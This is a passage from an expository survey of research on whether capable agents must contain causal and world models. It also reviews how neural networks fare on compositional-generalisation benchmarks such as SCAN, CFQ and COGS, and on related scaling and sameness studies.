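Richens and Everitt represent the environment as a causal Bayesian network. This consists of a set of variables, arrows that run from causes to effects, and a table for each variable that gives the probability of its values for every combination of values of its direct causes, or parents. The probability of a complete state of the environment is the product of the matching table entries:

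*P*(*v*<sub>1</sub>, …, *v*<sub>n</sub>) = *P*(*v*<sub>1</sub> | *pa*<sub>1</sub>) × … × *P*(*v*<sub>n</sub> | *pa*<sub>n</sub>),

where *pa*<sub>i</sub> stands for the values of the parents of variable *i*. An intervention changes the environment from outside. The simplest kind, written do(*X* = *x*), sets *X* to *x* whatever its causes would have produced. To predict the result, one drops the entry for *X* from the product and keeps all the others.

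Suppose it rains on half of all days, a commuter carries an umbrella on half of all days, and on 80% of days there is either both rain and an umbrella or neither. A network with an arrow from rain to umbrella fits these figures, and so does one with an arrow from umbrella to rain. They differ only in what they predict about interventions. If someone hands the commuter an umbrella, the chance of rain stays at 0.5 in the first network and rises to 0.8 in the second. Associative structure, which only links rain with umbrellas, doesn't distinguish the two networks.

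Richens and Everitt model a distribution shift as an intervention known to the agent. They use local interventions, which change a variable's value by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as moving an object to the left or swapping 0 and 1, and random mixtures of these. Adapting to a known shift is easier than adapting to an unannounced one, so the harder task requires everything the easier one does.

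### Reading a probability off a decision

Regret, written δ, is how far an agent's expected payoff falls short of the best possible. A simplified version of Richens and Everitt's proof shows how low regret reveals what an agent knows. The agent guesses the value of a variable *Y*, which is 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0, and scores one point for a correct guess. An observer who doesn't know the 0.8 wants to learn it by watching the agent. The observer tells the agent that, with probability *q*, an intervention will force *Y* to 0.

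*Y* is now 1 with probability (1 − *q*) × 0.8. The best guess is 1 as long as this is above 0.5, so it flips at *q* = 0.375, where (1 − *q*) × 0.8 = 0.5. The observer raises *q* until the agent changes its guess, then solves (1 − 0.375) × *p* = 0.5 to get *p* = 0.8.

The observer's estimate of *p* is less precise if the agent is imperfect. An agent with a regret of at most 0.08 may choose the worse guess whenever the two guesses' expected scores differ by 0.08 or less. It could then switch anywhere between *q* = 0.325 and *q* = 0.425, so the estimate could fall anywhere from 0.74 to 0.87. If the regret is at most 0.016, the estimate falls between 0.79 and 0.81.

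The same method reveals the direction of the arrows. The observer hands the commuter an umbrella, asks the agent to bet on rain, and tells it that an intervention will keep the day dry with probability *q*. If umbrellas caused rain, a good agent would bet on rain until *q* reached 0.375. Since they don't, the chance of rain is 0.5 when *q* is zero, and a good agent bets against rain as soon as *q* is above zero.

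Richens and Everitt prove that this works for whole networks. Let π<sub>σ</sub> be the agent's policy, its rule for choosing, after the shift σ, and let *U* be the payoff. Suppose that for every mixture σ of local interventions

E[*U* | π<sub>σ</sub>] ≥ E[*U* | best policy for σ] − δ.

Then someone who knows the payoff rule and the list of variables can calculate, from the agent's policies, a causal network with probabilities *P*′ that satisfy

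|*P*′(*v*<sub>i</sub> | *pa*<sub>i</sub>) − *P*(*v*<sub>i</sub> | *pa*<sub>i</sub>)| ≤ γ(δ),

where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. If the agent is optimal, the calculation recovers every variable that influences the payoff, including variables the agent never observes. If it is not, some weak arrows may be missing.

Conversely, an agent with a causal model whose probabilities are off by at most ε can find policies whose regret grows only in proportion to ε. Such a model is therefore necessary and sufficient for low regret under all these shifts.

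The theorem's exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a cause that changes how much an outcome varies without changing its average. A more serious restriction is the assumption that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, which holds for labelling a photograph but not for steering a robot. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) report in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

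The theorem also implies a limit on what can be learned from raw data. Records of which days had rain and which had umbrellas cannot show which causes which, however many days they cover. A learner trained only on such records can be sure of adapting to every shift only if it gets the causal direction from somewhere else, such as data from altered conditions or an assumption its designers built in.

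### Goals that take several steps

Many engineers hoped that agents could do without a model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from perceiving and reacting alone. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea with a proof, in a setting where the environment stays the same and the goals vary. The world model here is an estimate of the transition probabilities *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′.

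A goal can be a sequence, such as getting to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between sequences. Its depth *n* is the number of steps in the longest sequence. An agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible.

The proof again uses bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 30% of the time. The observer asks the robot to commit, with its first action, to one of two goals, either that at most *r* of the next ten pushes open the door or that more than *r* do. The chance of at most two openings is 38%, so when *r* = 2 a good robot bets on more than two. The chance of at most three is 65%, so when *r* = 3 it bets on at most three. From this switch the observer can infer that a push works between 26% and 36% of the time. Using more pushes narrows the range.

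In general, the recovered probabilities satisfy

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the door, at a depth of *n* = 101 and with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. With δ = 0.9, which allows the agent to reach only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the bound is about 0.2 at the same depth and 0.02 at a depth of 10,001. Even a mediocre agent must therefore have learned a lot if it still reaches a tenth of the best possible rate on very long tasks.

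An agent that cares only about the next step needs no such model. It has to know that pushing the door works better than pulling it, but not how often either works. It would behave the same way if the chances were 90% and 80% instead of 30% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that watching an optimal agent of this kind gives no useful bound on the transition probabilities.

They also recovered world models from agents that did not meet the theorem's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth tested, so the guarantee did not apply. The recovered models' average error was still low, and it shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts.

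A model of transitions contains less information than a causal network. If rain and umbrellas are both part of the state at the same moment, the transition probabilities usually don't show which causes which. An agent can therefore pursue every goal in one environment without knowing the causal direction, but it needs that knowledge to adapt when someone interferes with the umbrellas. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

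### Hidden states and patchy competence

Both theorems assume that the agent does well in every case. The world-model theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never acts at random. Several papers from 2026 relax these assumptions, with mixed results.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires low regret only on average and allows random choices. Low average regret restricts an agent mainly on clear-cut bets. If one option wins 90% of the time and the other 10%, choosing the wrong one in a tenth of cases lowers the success rate by 8.9% of its maximum. If the chances are 55% and 45%, the same error rate lowers it by only 1.8%. Low average regret is still enough to recover the transition probabilities with a small average error. These probabilities describe what an action would lead to, but they do not in general determine what would have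 happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion.

According to *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), the recovery works even when the agent can't see which state it is in. This is surprising because it means that even an agent in total darkness must know the layout of its world. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline, so after the opening bet the agent can wander at random until it has pushed the door often enough, and it may achieve the goal without noticing. It needs to know the odds only to place the bet. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent to which everything looked the same could be optimal without knowing anything about the layout.

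Nayebi's goals under partial observability refer to observations, so the conclusion is weaker. Different hidden worlds can produce the same observations, so low regret is not enough to identify the hidden transition probabilities. But the agent's memory must still distinguish between any two histories that lead to clearly different predictions in the tests, though it need not make distinctions that the tests don't cover.

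Yamin and colleagues reach a similar result for agents that move between environments without being told which one they are in. Suppose that two mazes contain a junction that looks the same, but the exit is to the left in one and to the right in the other. Let *D* be the distance between the memory states with which the agent arrives in the two mazes, from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). Then

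*D* ≥ 1 − η<sub>1</sub> − η<sub>2</sub>, with η<sub>i</sub> = ε / (ρ γ<sup>t<sub>i</sub></sup> *g*),

where ε is the agent's shortfall from the best possible value, ρ the lowest probability with which a near-optimal agent reaches the junction, γ<sup>t<sub>i</sub></sup> the discount for reaching it after *t*<sub>i</sub> steps, and *g* the value lost by turning the wrong way. If ε = 0.09, ρ = 1, *g* = 1 and the discount is 0.9 in both mazes, *D* is at least 0.8. If the mazes differ only in ways that never change the best action, the agent's memory need not separate them.

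In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether any real agent can meet the requirement of competence on all goals. They prove that, for any fixed standard, a non-optimal agent that chooses actions from its current state alone will fall below that standard on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best success rate depends only on that transition's probability. If the agent does well on these goals, its behaviour can be used to estimate that probability. For goals of depth 100, the estimate's guaranteed maximum error is about 0.7 percentage points, compared with about 5.3 under the earlier theorem.

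In a maze with 625 positions, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both lay on transitions that had passed the test. When a pen and paper lay on transitions that had failed it, the agent often got stuck in loops. The experiment shows that the test can find the accurate parts of a model, but these agents planned with an explicit, incomplete model, so it doesn't show that other kinds of agent have one. The test also needs a good estimate of the true probability to compare with. Lu and colleagues prove that without such a check, one can explain an agent's failures by assuming it has a wrong model under which its behaviour would make sense.

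### Environments with varying objects

A causal Bayesian network has a fixed list of variables, but the number of cars and pedestrians varies from street to street. Ejaz and Bareinboim handle this with relational structural causal models. These are relational in the full sense and specify types of objects, types of relations and one rule for each attribute. In their traffic example, a single rule determines whether a car brakes, based on the signals that control it and any pedestrians in its path. For a street with three cars, the model applies the rule three times, each time with that car's own signals and pedestrians.

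Having the right relations is not enough to make the rule learnable, as the example of the car with two signals showed. Ejaz and Bareinboim then ask what extra knowledge would be enough. One answer is a relational causal graph, a diagram of which attributes affect which others and through which relations. If there are no hidden factors, a learner with this graph can transfer what it has learned to any car whose surroundings match those of a car in the training data. For example, it can use a training car with one signal and two pedestrians to make predictions about a new car with one signal and two pedestrians. If the diagram also shows that one "walk" signal has the same effect as two, the learner can make predictions about the car with two signals after training only on cars with one.

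Watching traffic also leaves some questions about interventions unanswered. Pedestrians tend to cross when cars brake, partly because cars brake for them and partly because the same signal controls both. To predict what happens when a police officer waves a pedestrian across, a model has to separate these two causes.

In simulations, Ejaz and Bareinboim trained neural networks that followed the causal diagram, with one network shared by all cars, on 10,000 samples from each training scene. They used these networks to estimate how likely a car in another scene was to brake if someone made all the pedestrians in its path cross. Where the theory says the answer can be worked out from the training data, the error was often about a hundred times smaller than for networks that ignored the relations or used them without the diagram. After training on a scene where no car had more than one signal,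 the networks did badly on a car with two, as the theory predicts. Adding a second training scene restored their accuracy. The designers supplied the diagram, so these results show how useful it is but not whether a network would discover it.

Richens and Everitt's theorem applies to each scene separately. An agent that copes with every intervention in a hundred scenes must have learned a causal model of each, but the proof doesn't require those models to share a rule, such as one for braking. The agent could store a separate model for each scene, and would need a shared rule only for scenes it did not train on.

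### Extracting a model and having one

The agent that guessed *Y* could store the number 0.8 and calculate the best guess for each *q*, or it could store only the instruction "guess 1 if *q* is below 0.375". The observer would extract 0.8 from both, but in the case of the stored instruction, the observer does the arithmetic that turns 0.375 into 0.8, using the payoff rule. If the payoff changes so that a correct guess of 1 is worth three points, an agent that stored 0.8 can work out that it should now switch at *q* = 0.6875, while the other lacks the number it needs for that calculation.

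Richens and Everitt call the agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, which is true of both agents. Richens and colleagues likewise note that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. The argument for a stronger reading is that an agent cannot store a separate instruction for each of infinitely many possible shifts, and a model is a compact way to produce all the right answers. That is plausible, but it does not follow from the theorems alone, which put no limit on the agent's size and do not rule out other compact methods.

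The proofs also don't establish what form this information takes. The agent's designers may have built in variables and arrows, its weights may hold the same information with no separate part for any variable, or it may write out a diagram each time it has to decide. All three produce a policy, which is all the observer sees. To find out which one a system uses, researchers have to examine its activations or give it a task that only a reusable model would help with, as when they test whether a network trained on planetary orbits applies the law of gravity.

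Richens and Everitt's theorem requires low regret under every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable, including hidden ones, and no existing system has been shown to come close to this. The theorem also implies that a system without an accurate causal model will do badly under some shift, though that shift may never occur in practice. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to a smaller set of shifts have learned a less complete causal model. A system can therefore pass a fairly demanding test of out-of-distribution generalisation with only the parts of the causal model that the test requires.

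## Training on some combinations and testing on others

Proofs can show what a network must have learned if it meets some ideal standard, but not what an ordinary network will learn from ordinary training. To find that out, researchers train a network on some combinations of familiar parts and test it on combinations they withheld. They generate the data themselves, so they know exactly which combinations are new.

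### "Jump twice"

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, the best-known early test. It has 20,910 commands in a tiny version of English, and the network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump around right" becomes a right turn and a jump, repeated four times. A person who knows what "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" mean can work out "jump twice".

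Lake and Baroni first trained recurrent networks on a random 80% of the commands, and the best network got 99.8% of the remaining commands right. They then trained networks on every command that did not involve jumping, plus the single command "jump". The best of these got only 1.2% of the other jumping commands right. When they repeated this with "turn left" instead of "jump", the best network got 90.3% right. The training commands included the phrase "turn left" only by itself, but they included the action in many combinations, since commands such as "walk left" also involve turning left.

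The networks' encodings help explain the failure. Lake and Baroni compared them by the cosine of the angle between vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. "Run" was close to "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65), but the nearest command to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. The network had grouped verbs that appeared in similar contexts, and "jump" was outside the group. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that the failure is partly due to the test, because the data contain little evidence that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking, which a person already knows. With eight longer "jump" commands in the training data, the score rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. The networks could generalise about jumping, but they needed far more examples than a person would.

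The networks also did poorly on longer action sequences. After training on commands that take up to 22 actions, the best network got 20.8% of commands that take more right. When Lake and Baroni gave it the correct length of each answer, it still got only 60.2% right.

### Questions about films and sentences about hedgehogs

In SCAN, the experimenters chose by hand what to withhold from training. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) automated this choice in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*. Their dataset, CFQ, contains 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people who make them, which the network must translate into database queries. If the training data include "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", the test might ask "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" An algorithm splits the questions so that each rule is about equally common in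 training and testing, while the combinations of rules differ as much as possible.

Three kinds of network got 97–99% right on random splits but 15–19% on these harder ones. Accuracy fell as the combinations differed more between training and testing. This difference accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length accounted for only 11–22%. The most common mistake was to leave something out, such as the word "female" in "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?"

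*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) tested networks on translating English sentences into logical formulas. The training data might include "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", while the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog". As with the person on top of the cat, a familiar item appears in a new role. COGS has 21 such gaps between training and test data. Networks got 96–99% right on familiar kinds of sentence and 16–35% on the gaps, and scores varied by several points between runs that differed only in their random starting weights. New sentence structures were harder than new positions for a word. For example, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" appeared only as objects in training and as subjects in the test.

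Later work showed that these low scores could be improved. *ReCOGS* (2023) traced part of the difficulty of COGS to incidental details of the notation networks had to write their answers in. In 2023, an ordinary transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, got 94% right on the 18 gaps that concern words. The best average in 2020 was 35% over all 21 gaps, which means at most 41% on those 18.

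Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, tested language models with up to 540 billion weights. When they fine-tuned the models (trained them further on the task), larger ones generally did no better on new combinations and sometimes did worse. When they put examples in the prompt instead, larger models did better, but much smaller fine-tuned models usually outperformed them.

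The way people wrote the prompt mattered more. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2023), a version of GPT-3 scored at least 99% on every SCAN split, including the one by length. The prompt contained 14 worked examples and had the model break a long command into shorter ones and solve those first. With a prompt for step-by-step reasoning but without this decomposition, the model scored 16%. The improvement came from run-time structure, and the people who wrote the prompt supplied the method for dividing up commands.

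### A new language every time

In 2017, Lake and Baroni suggested another remedy, training a network on many small tasks with similar rules so that it would have to learn how to pick up rules. They carried this out in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) and called the method meta-learning for compositionality.

Each task has its own miniature language. In the one that people were also tested on, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Dax fep" means three red circles, because "fep" means "three times". "Wif blicket dax" means green, red, green. "Dax kiki lug" means blue, red, because "kiki" reverses the order of what comes before and after it. The learner gets 14 examples like these, with no explanation, and then has to translate new phrases such as "wif blicket dax kiki lug", which means blue, green, red, green.

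Lake and Baroni trained a transformer with 1.4 million weights on 100,000 such tasks, each with a randomly generated grammar. A word that meant a colour in one task could mean an operation in the next, so memorising word meanings did not help. The network received the examples and the question as a single input. Its weights were fixed after training, so it had to work out each new language from the examples in that input.

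Twenty-five people answered correctly 80.7% of the time, and the network, given the same examples, did so 82.4% of the time. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. The network also made mistakes that people make, such as translating every word into a single circle, even words that stood for operations.

Lake and Baroni deliberately trained the network to give human-like wrong answers about as often as people did, so the closeness of these scores is less impressive than it looks. A more informative result is that the best of ten training runs got every question right when the network gave its most likely answer each time.

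Lake and Baroni also applied the method to SCAN and COGS, shuffling the meanings of words to turn one training set into many. The same transformer served for both kinds of training:

| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, random split | 100% | 99.98% |
| SCAN, "jump" in new commands | 0.73% | 99.78% |
| SCAN, "around right" in new commands | 48.87% | 99.96% |
| COGS, the 18 gaps that concern words | 93.92% | 99.13% |

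However, the meta-trained network got nothing right on SCAN's longer sequences or on the three COGS gaps that involve new sentence structures. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) suggests that the two kinds of gap differ so much because a network can close the gaps that concern words by learning to fill fixed templates. Shuffling the meanings of words gives the network much practice at filling templates but none at building new ones.

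### How far the learned rules reach

Lake and Baroni presented their results as a successful answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but two groups of critics disagree. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, examined the 200 grammars that Lake and Baroni had set aside to check the network's progress. No training grammar matched any of them exactly. But if one ignores which word or colour stands for what, 179 used a set of operations that had already occurred in training. The network could therefore have memorised sets of operations and learned to work out these assignments from the examples.

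Woydt and colleagues also tested the network repeatedly on each grammar, and in the worst cases only 41%, 52% and 54% of its answers were correct. In the 41% case, it treated a word that meant "repeat twice" as if it meant "repeat three times". The examples contained the word only once, in a phrase that also included the word for "three times". Checking the guess against this example would have revealed a problem, but the network produces its answer in one go, without a checking step.

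Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the version of the network that had trained only on correct answers, so its errors can't be imitations of human ones. They kept the examples from the original experiment, wrote 100 new questions, and asked each one with every possible assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 questions right under every assignment and 25 wrong under every assignment. On the other 24, success depended on which word stood for which colour, which should make no difference. For one instruction, the network was right 62% of the time when the colour it had met only in isolation was green, and 16% of the time when it was yellow.

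Lake suggested in an email that the order of the examples might be responsible. When Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffled the order, accuracy on this instruction rose from 46% to 64%, or from 70% to 86% if one also accepts a second reading of the instruction. This supports Lake's suggestion but also shows a further weakness, since a learner that has worked out the rules should not be affected by the order of the examples.

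Goodale and Mascarenhas's most telling experiment tested whether a network could learn a word meaning "repeat *n* times". Every rule in the training stream had produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn the word when *n* was between two and eight, though less reliably towards the upper end. It could not learn the word when *n* was nine, or when *n* was one, which only requires leaving the phrase as it is. They then trained a new network without any rules that produced four circles. It could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, although it could do so for neighbouring numbers. They expect that people would fill this gap easily, which seems very likely, but they did not test this.

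Lake and Baroni had already conceded much of this. They wrote that meta-learning alone will not enable a standard network to generalise to tasks unlike those in its training, and they themselves reported the failures on longer sequences. The dispute is mostly about how much to claim. The network, whose architecture had no special parts for handling rules, learned to combine rules from a particular family but not to acquire rules in general. The method also needed people who knew what kind of rules the tests would contain and could generate 100,000 tasks with such rules. It therefore moves a good deal of the designers' knowledge from the architecture into the training data.

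Goodale and Mascarenhas add that even flawless answers would not resolve Fodor and Pylyshyn's question of why every mind is systematic. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes systematic behaviour from systematic representations, which are what Fodor and Pylyshyn meant by compositionality. The failures with yellow circles and ninefold repetition matter whether we judge systematicity by behaviour or by representations.

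### Scaling with interchangeable parts

Meta-learning changes what a network practises, but Redhardt and colleagues asked whether more ordinary training would be enough. They used tasks made of interchangeable modules, each a table of weights. A task adds up a few of the tables, each at one of six strengths, to make a small network that turns input numbers into output numbers. With 16 modules, there are 560 ways to choose three, and 120,960 tasks once the strengths are included. The learner is a plain feedforward network that receives an input and a description of the task and must produce the output.

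The learner could memorise each task separately, but the number of neurons it would need grows exponentially with the number of modules per task. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a plain network can instead approximate the whole family of tasks with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a network, but in their experiments training did find a solution that generalised. Performance on unseen combinations improved with more training tasks and larger networks, and the number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. They found the same pattern in a second family of tasks, in which an agent acts on combinations of preferences in a grid world.

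The way the researchers described the task to the network made little difference, provided the network was large enough. They tried a plain list of modules and strengths, a sentence, a scrambled code, and a set of example inputs and outputs. For 16 modules in groups of three, the networks' outputs on unseen combinations accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the correct outputs, whichever description the networks received.

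They then fitted linear readouts to the networks' third layer to recover the list of modules and strengths. The readouts accounted for 90–99% of the variation for every kind of description. When the description was a set of examples, a linear readout of the description itself did worse than always guessing the average, so the network must have worked out the list and put it into a form that a weighted sum can read. Some smaller networks received the list directly, with its attributes perfectly separated, but still failed on new combinations. The list was no longer linearly readable in their deeper layers.

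Redhardt and colleagues also prove a theorem about when a task's parts must be recoverable. If a network gives the right output 99% of the time over all tasks and inputs, and any two different tasks give the same output on fewer than 80% of inputs, then the task's parts can be recovered from its description at least 90% of the time. This is possible because the network's outputs match the right task more closely than any other. The theorem is a weak necessity result, since it implies only that the description contains the information in some form, not where the network keeps it. Experiments on these networks found that the information becomes linearly readable, but the theorem doesn't require this. The necessity theorem for attribute structure does require a linear form, but only for linear readouts that meet strict conditions.

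More training tasks helped only if they covered the space of possible tasks. Every module has to appear somewhere in training, and no group of modules may appear only with its own members. If modules 1 to 8 never occur in the same task as modules 9 to 16, different families of tasks fit the training data equally well but disagree about tasks that mix the two groups, so the network can't learn from the data which family is right. Making some modules much more common than the others did no harm, but making some rare noticeably reduced performance.

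### More pictures or more kinds of picture

Uselis and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion in their 2025 study of data scaling. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, to name two attributes that vary across pictures, such as colour and shape. Their method favoured the networks, including by using test scores to choose which stage of training to evaluate.

Three colours and three shapes, for example, make nine combinations. Networks trained on six of them, with each colour and each shape appearing in two, were nearly perfect on pictures of those six. On the other three, accuracy dropped by 27–95%, although for at least one attribute in each set of pictures it dropped by only 3–17%. Replacing ResNet-50 with a Vision Transformer did not help.

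Uselis and colleagues then quadrupled the number of pictures without adding combinations, and accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60–80% lower than on familiar ones. This is their main evidence that more data alone is not enough, but the design of the experiment limits what we can conclude from it. Each value occurred in only one training combination, so every red item might be a square, every blue one a circle and every green one a triangle. A network could then name the colour by looking at the shape and make no mistakes in training. More pictures of the same combinations would not correct it, because either feature would still give the right answer.

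Adding variety worked much better. Accuracy on unseen combinations rose when Uselis and colleagues increased the number of values for each attribute, and also when they kept the values fixed and added combinations. The representations changed as well:

- With under a tenth of the possible combinations in training, the networks' answers for unseen ones were no better than chance. Even a linear probe that had trained on every combination could not reliably read the attributes from their representations.
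- With between a quarter and three-quarters of the combinations, a probe could read the attributes almost perfectly, but the networks got only 60–80% of unseen combinations right.
- Above three-quarters, a sum of one vector per attribute value explained more than 80% of the variation in the representations, and accuracy on unseen combinations passed 90% on most of the image sets.

At the middle stage, the network contained the information about colour and shape, but a readout trained only on familiar combinations could not use it on new ones. Probing the network then would give the misleading impression that it had learned everything it needed.

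Three colours and three shapes are enough to show why, as Uselis and colleagues prove, a representation that is a sum of parts needs only two combinations per value. Suppose that the training data include the red square, red circle, blue circle, blue triangle, green triangle and green square. The red triangle is missing, but its vector follows from three of the others:

red circle − blue circle + blue triangle = red triangle.

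The circle and blue parts cancel. The other missing combinations follow in the same way, so a readout that is correct on the six training vectors has enough information for the remaining three. This works only if the training combinations are linked by shared colours and shapes. If red and blue only occurred with squares and circles, while green and yellow only occurred with triangles and stars, each colour and shape would still appear in two combinations, but no series of additions and subtractions would produce the vector for the red triangle.

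In the basic experiment, the networks also had two combinations per value, yet they failed to generalise. The proof assumes a representation that is already a sum of parts, and training on six combinations did not produce one. A network may therefore need many combinations to learn this structure, after which a few may be enough to apply it to new values.

Models pretrained on large collections of images might be able to skip the demanding stage. Uselis and colleagues tested this in several such models by estimating a vector for each attribute value from two combinations. For each set of images, the best model got more than 90% of unseen combinations right on some attribute. CLIP was strongest on colour and a version of DINO was strongest on shape, but no model was reliable on everything. Training the models' readouts on more combinations improved all of them, so pretraining had supplied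 only part of the structure.

### How far the two studies agree

Both studies found that ordinary networks, with no special components for combining things, can learn to handle new combinations. Success was associated with representations from which a linear readout could recover the parts of a combination. In both studies, whether extra data helped depended on how well the training data covered the possible combinations. By "scaling" data, Redhardt and colleagues mean adding tasks, which are new combinations, while Uselis and colleagues mean adding pictures of old combinations.

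The two teams even expect failure under nearly the same condition. Redhardt and colleagues require that no group of parts appear only with its own members. The training set in which each colour has its own shape breaks this rule, and so does the one in which red and blue never appear with triangles and stars. If both teams had run both kinds of experiment, they might well have written similar papers.

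The studies differ on how much coverage a network needs. Redhardt and colleagues found that the fraction of tasks required shrinks as the number of possible tasks grows, whereas the image networks often needed most of the combinations. One likely reason is that Redhardt and colleagues gave their networks a full description of each task, so the networks only had to use its parts. The image networks had to discover colour and shape among pixels, where many other features predict the right answer on familiar pictures. Another likely reason is that a grid of two attributes is small and easy to memorise. Uselis and colleagues found that larger grids improved results, which is consistent with this. Real images vary in hundreds of ways at once, which makes memorising harder but also leaves far more combinations missing, and neither study shows which effect is stronger.

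### Learning what "same" means

In all these experiments, the test combined parts that had appeared in training. Sameness is a stricter test because the items can be new. Someone who understands "same" can apply it to two copies of an object they have never seen. Marcus's example of the network that could not copy the last digit of a binary number suggested that plain networks can't do this.

A plain network can compute whether two items are the same. Let *a* and *b* be the vectors for the items, and let one layer contain two units for each pair of entries *a*<sub>i</sub> and *b*<sub>i</sub>. One unit outputs *a*<sub>i</sub> − *b*<sub>i</sub> when this is positive, the other outputs *b*<sub>i</sub> − *a*<sub>i</sub> when that is positive, and each outputs 0 otherwise. The sum of all the units is Σ|*a*<sub>i</sub> − *b*<sub>i</sub>|, which is 0 if the items are identical and greater than 0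 if they are not. For (1, 0.5) and (1, 0.2), it is 0.3. The calculation does not depend on whether the items appeared in the training data, but it is uncertain whether training on examples leads to weights that work like this.

Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, represented items as random vectors and trained networks to judge whether two items were the same. The networks generalised to items that had not appeared in training. They also learned sequences with the pattern ABA from correct examples alone, a task close to one that seven-month-old infants managed.

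Geiger and colleagues then tested whether a network could judge if two pairs stand in the same relation, which most monkeys find hard. A network trained only on single pairs could do this without further training when they applied it to each pair and then to its own two outputs. Because they chose to reuse the network this way, the result is weaker evidence about what a plain network would do by itself. It does suggest that judging a relation between relations requires no additional mechanism once a network represents "same" in a form that it can compare.

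Marcus's network failed on an input that never varied in training, whereas every entry of a random vector varies from item to item. A network trained on random vectors therefore gets practice with every input, and a new item falls in a region that the training items already cover. So the coverage of the training data matters for sameness, as it does for combinations of attributes. This is consistent with the meta-trained transformer's failure to learn "repeat once", a rule that just returns its argument unchanged but fell outside the range of rules the transformer had practised.

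### Natural data

Redhardt and colleagues could check whether their training tasks covered the space because they had made the modules themselves. Nobody has a list of the modules that make up photographs or text. As they point out, the process that generates real data is mostly unknown, so one can't say in advance which training set would be enough. Natural data also contain a few very common things and a great many rare ones, and rare modules caused trouble in their experiments.

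Synthetic tests can also overstate how well a model generalises. The networks that failed on "jump" began with random weights and learned only from SCAN. A language model trained on a large part of the internet has already learned that jumping and walking are both things people do. Its training data may also include SCAN, which has been public for years, and discussions of the answers. A high score alone does not show whether the model combined familiar parts or remembered the answers.

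Even the most realistic of these tests are simpler than ordinary English. Kim and Linzen estimate that the constructions in COGS account for 70–80% of naturally occurring English sentences, but each sentence in COGS has only one meaning, expressed as a single formula. A network that always combined parts in the same way would pass COGS but still misread idioms such as "kicked the bucket".

Redhardt and colleagues took one step towards natural data by giving four image-generation models prompts that combined several concepts. They used a vision-language model to judge whether each picture matched its prompt, and fitted linear readouts to the generators' internal activations to recover the concepts. Concepts were easier to recover for the kinds of prompt on which the generators succeeded more often. This agrees with their synthetic results, but it could also arise if some concepts are simply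 harder both to recover and to draw. The same kinds of prompt tended to be hard for all four models, which fits that explanation.

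## Building structure in and measuring the gain

If networks need structure to generalise, giving it to them should help. Designers can build it into the architecture or add it through training. The gain may be in data efficiency, where a structured network needs fewer examples than a plain one to reach the same score, or in final ability, where it reaches scores that the plain network can't reach with any amount of data.

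### Messages between objects

A graph network keeps a vector for each object in a scene and a link for each pair of related objects. Battaglia and colleagues described a general form of it in 2018. The network updates its vectors in rounds of message passing, each with three steps:

1. For every link, a small network takes the vectors of the two objects and computes a message.
2. The graph network adds up the messages that arrive at each object.
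3. A second small network combines this total with the object's old vector to make a new one.

Suppose the task is to work out the load on each block in a tower whose blocks weigh 3, 2 and 4 from top to bottom. After training, each block might pass the block below it a message equal to its own weight plus the load on it. In the first round, the middle block receives 3 and the bottom block receives 2, because all loads start at zero. In the second round, the middle block's message is 2 + 3 = 5, which is the correct load on the bottom block. The same two small networks can work out the loads in a tower of ten blocks in nine rounds, because they treat all links and all blocks alike. A plain network that takes a list of three weights has no input for a fourth block.

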